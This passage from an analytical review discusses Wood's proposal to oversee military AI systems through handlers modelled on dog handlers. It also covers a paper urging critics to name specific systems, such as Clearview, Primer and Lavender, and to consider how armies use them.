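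Wood admits that AI systems differ from dogs in several ways. A fault in one networked system can spread to many weapons, while a dog's mistake is confined to that dog. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or frenzy, whereas AI systems fail because of programming errors, bad training data or enemy interference. An AI system's error may also be a sign of a fault that will recur, while a dog's is usually isolated. If the officer finds one civil defence worker wrongly listed, he or she should therefore check every name on the list.

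Attachment is another difference between dogs and robots, because an army buys robots partly so that it can lose them instead of people. Wood cites a 2009 report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. He suggests attaching handlers to a program that the army can load into different machines, so that losing a machine would not mean losing the partner. Finally, a dog can be sincere, but it is unclear how an AI system could be. Wood uses research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who separate trust in someone's performance from trust in their sincerity and ethics. Handlers of AI systems may have to work with less of the second kind of trust.

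The proposal's weak point is its reliance on intuition. As far as Wang and colleagues knew, Go players had used KataGo for years without exploiting its ring weakness. Deliberate attempts to break the system, which Wood recommends, are more likely to reveal such faults than daily use, but they may need more expertise and computing power than a handler has. A confident "gut feeling" about a system could also be automation bias, so armies would have to test whether handlers predict failures better than other users.

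Making handlers responsible could also turn them into moral crumple zones. The risk is smaller if they have all the powers that Wood describes. If an army called the officer a handler but gave him 20 seconds and an order to approve, it would be making him responsible without giving him those powers.

Wood also wants handlers to view AI systems as teammates, although he doesn't think the systems are agents. A critic could object that this teaches soldiers something Wood himself believes is untrue, but he replies that the attitude is useful whatever the machine is. He argues that people will be careless with an unpredictable system if they treat it like a hammer, but will stay alert and still know who is in charge if they treat it like a dog. This is plausible, but he doesn't report a test of it, and the case of the soldier who risked his life for a robot suggests that the attitude can go too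 far.

### Naming the system

In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) question the habit of discussing "AI" as one thing. They survey military systems from target recommendation to email and conclude that an objection to one kind often doesn't apply to another. They ask researchers, developers and policymakers to name the system they mean and state its particular risks and benefits. They offer no general rule about who is responsible, because the problems vary from system to system.

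Two products for processing intelligence show why they want this. Clearview AI sells face recognition software, so a critic should ask whether it misidentifies people from some ethnic groups more than others. Primer sells software that analyses intercepted speech. Its users need to worry more about dialect than appearance, because the software could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious, and correcting ethnic bias in face recognition would not prevent that.

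Naming the system can also show that a claim about it is weak. The maker of a South Korean anti-tank missile advertises that it trained the missile's algorithm on more than 800,000 frames. Wood and colleagues point out that this is only about nine hours of film at the standard 24 frames a second. The number sounds less impressive that way, although the developers may have picked varied still images, which would teach the algorithm more than nine hours of continuous film.

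In the florist's case, the right questions depend on the kind of software involved. If a fixed rule raised the alert, an investigator should ask who wrote the rule and how often it is right. If a machine-learning model raised it, she should also ask about the training data. If a chatbot had drafted the Valentine's Day explanation for the analyst to approve, the investigator would first need to check whether it had made up the previous year's deposits.

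Wood and colleagues consider software that recommends targets more troubling than software that only processes intelligence, because officers can hand it the decision about who might die. They add in a note that both kinds can make the same mistakes. For example, the Israeli software that monitored evacuations did not choose targets, but a wrong estimate from it could still lead to many deaths. The distinction between processing data and recommending targets, which Bode also uses, is therefore only a rough guide to danger.

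An accurate name can still mislead. Wood and colleagues, like the Israeli army, describe Lavender as essentially a database. Someone who heard only the word "database" would have no reason to ask about the scores or the threshold.

For reasons of length, the paper also leaves out how armies use each system, though Wood and colleagues acknowledge that the context and the limits on use usually matter more to whether a system is acceptable than the system itself. According to Abraham's sources, the army began letting officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking the evidence early in the Gaza war. A critic who named the software correctly but didn't ask how officers were allowed to use it would have missed that change.
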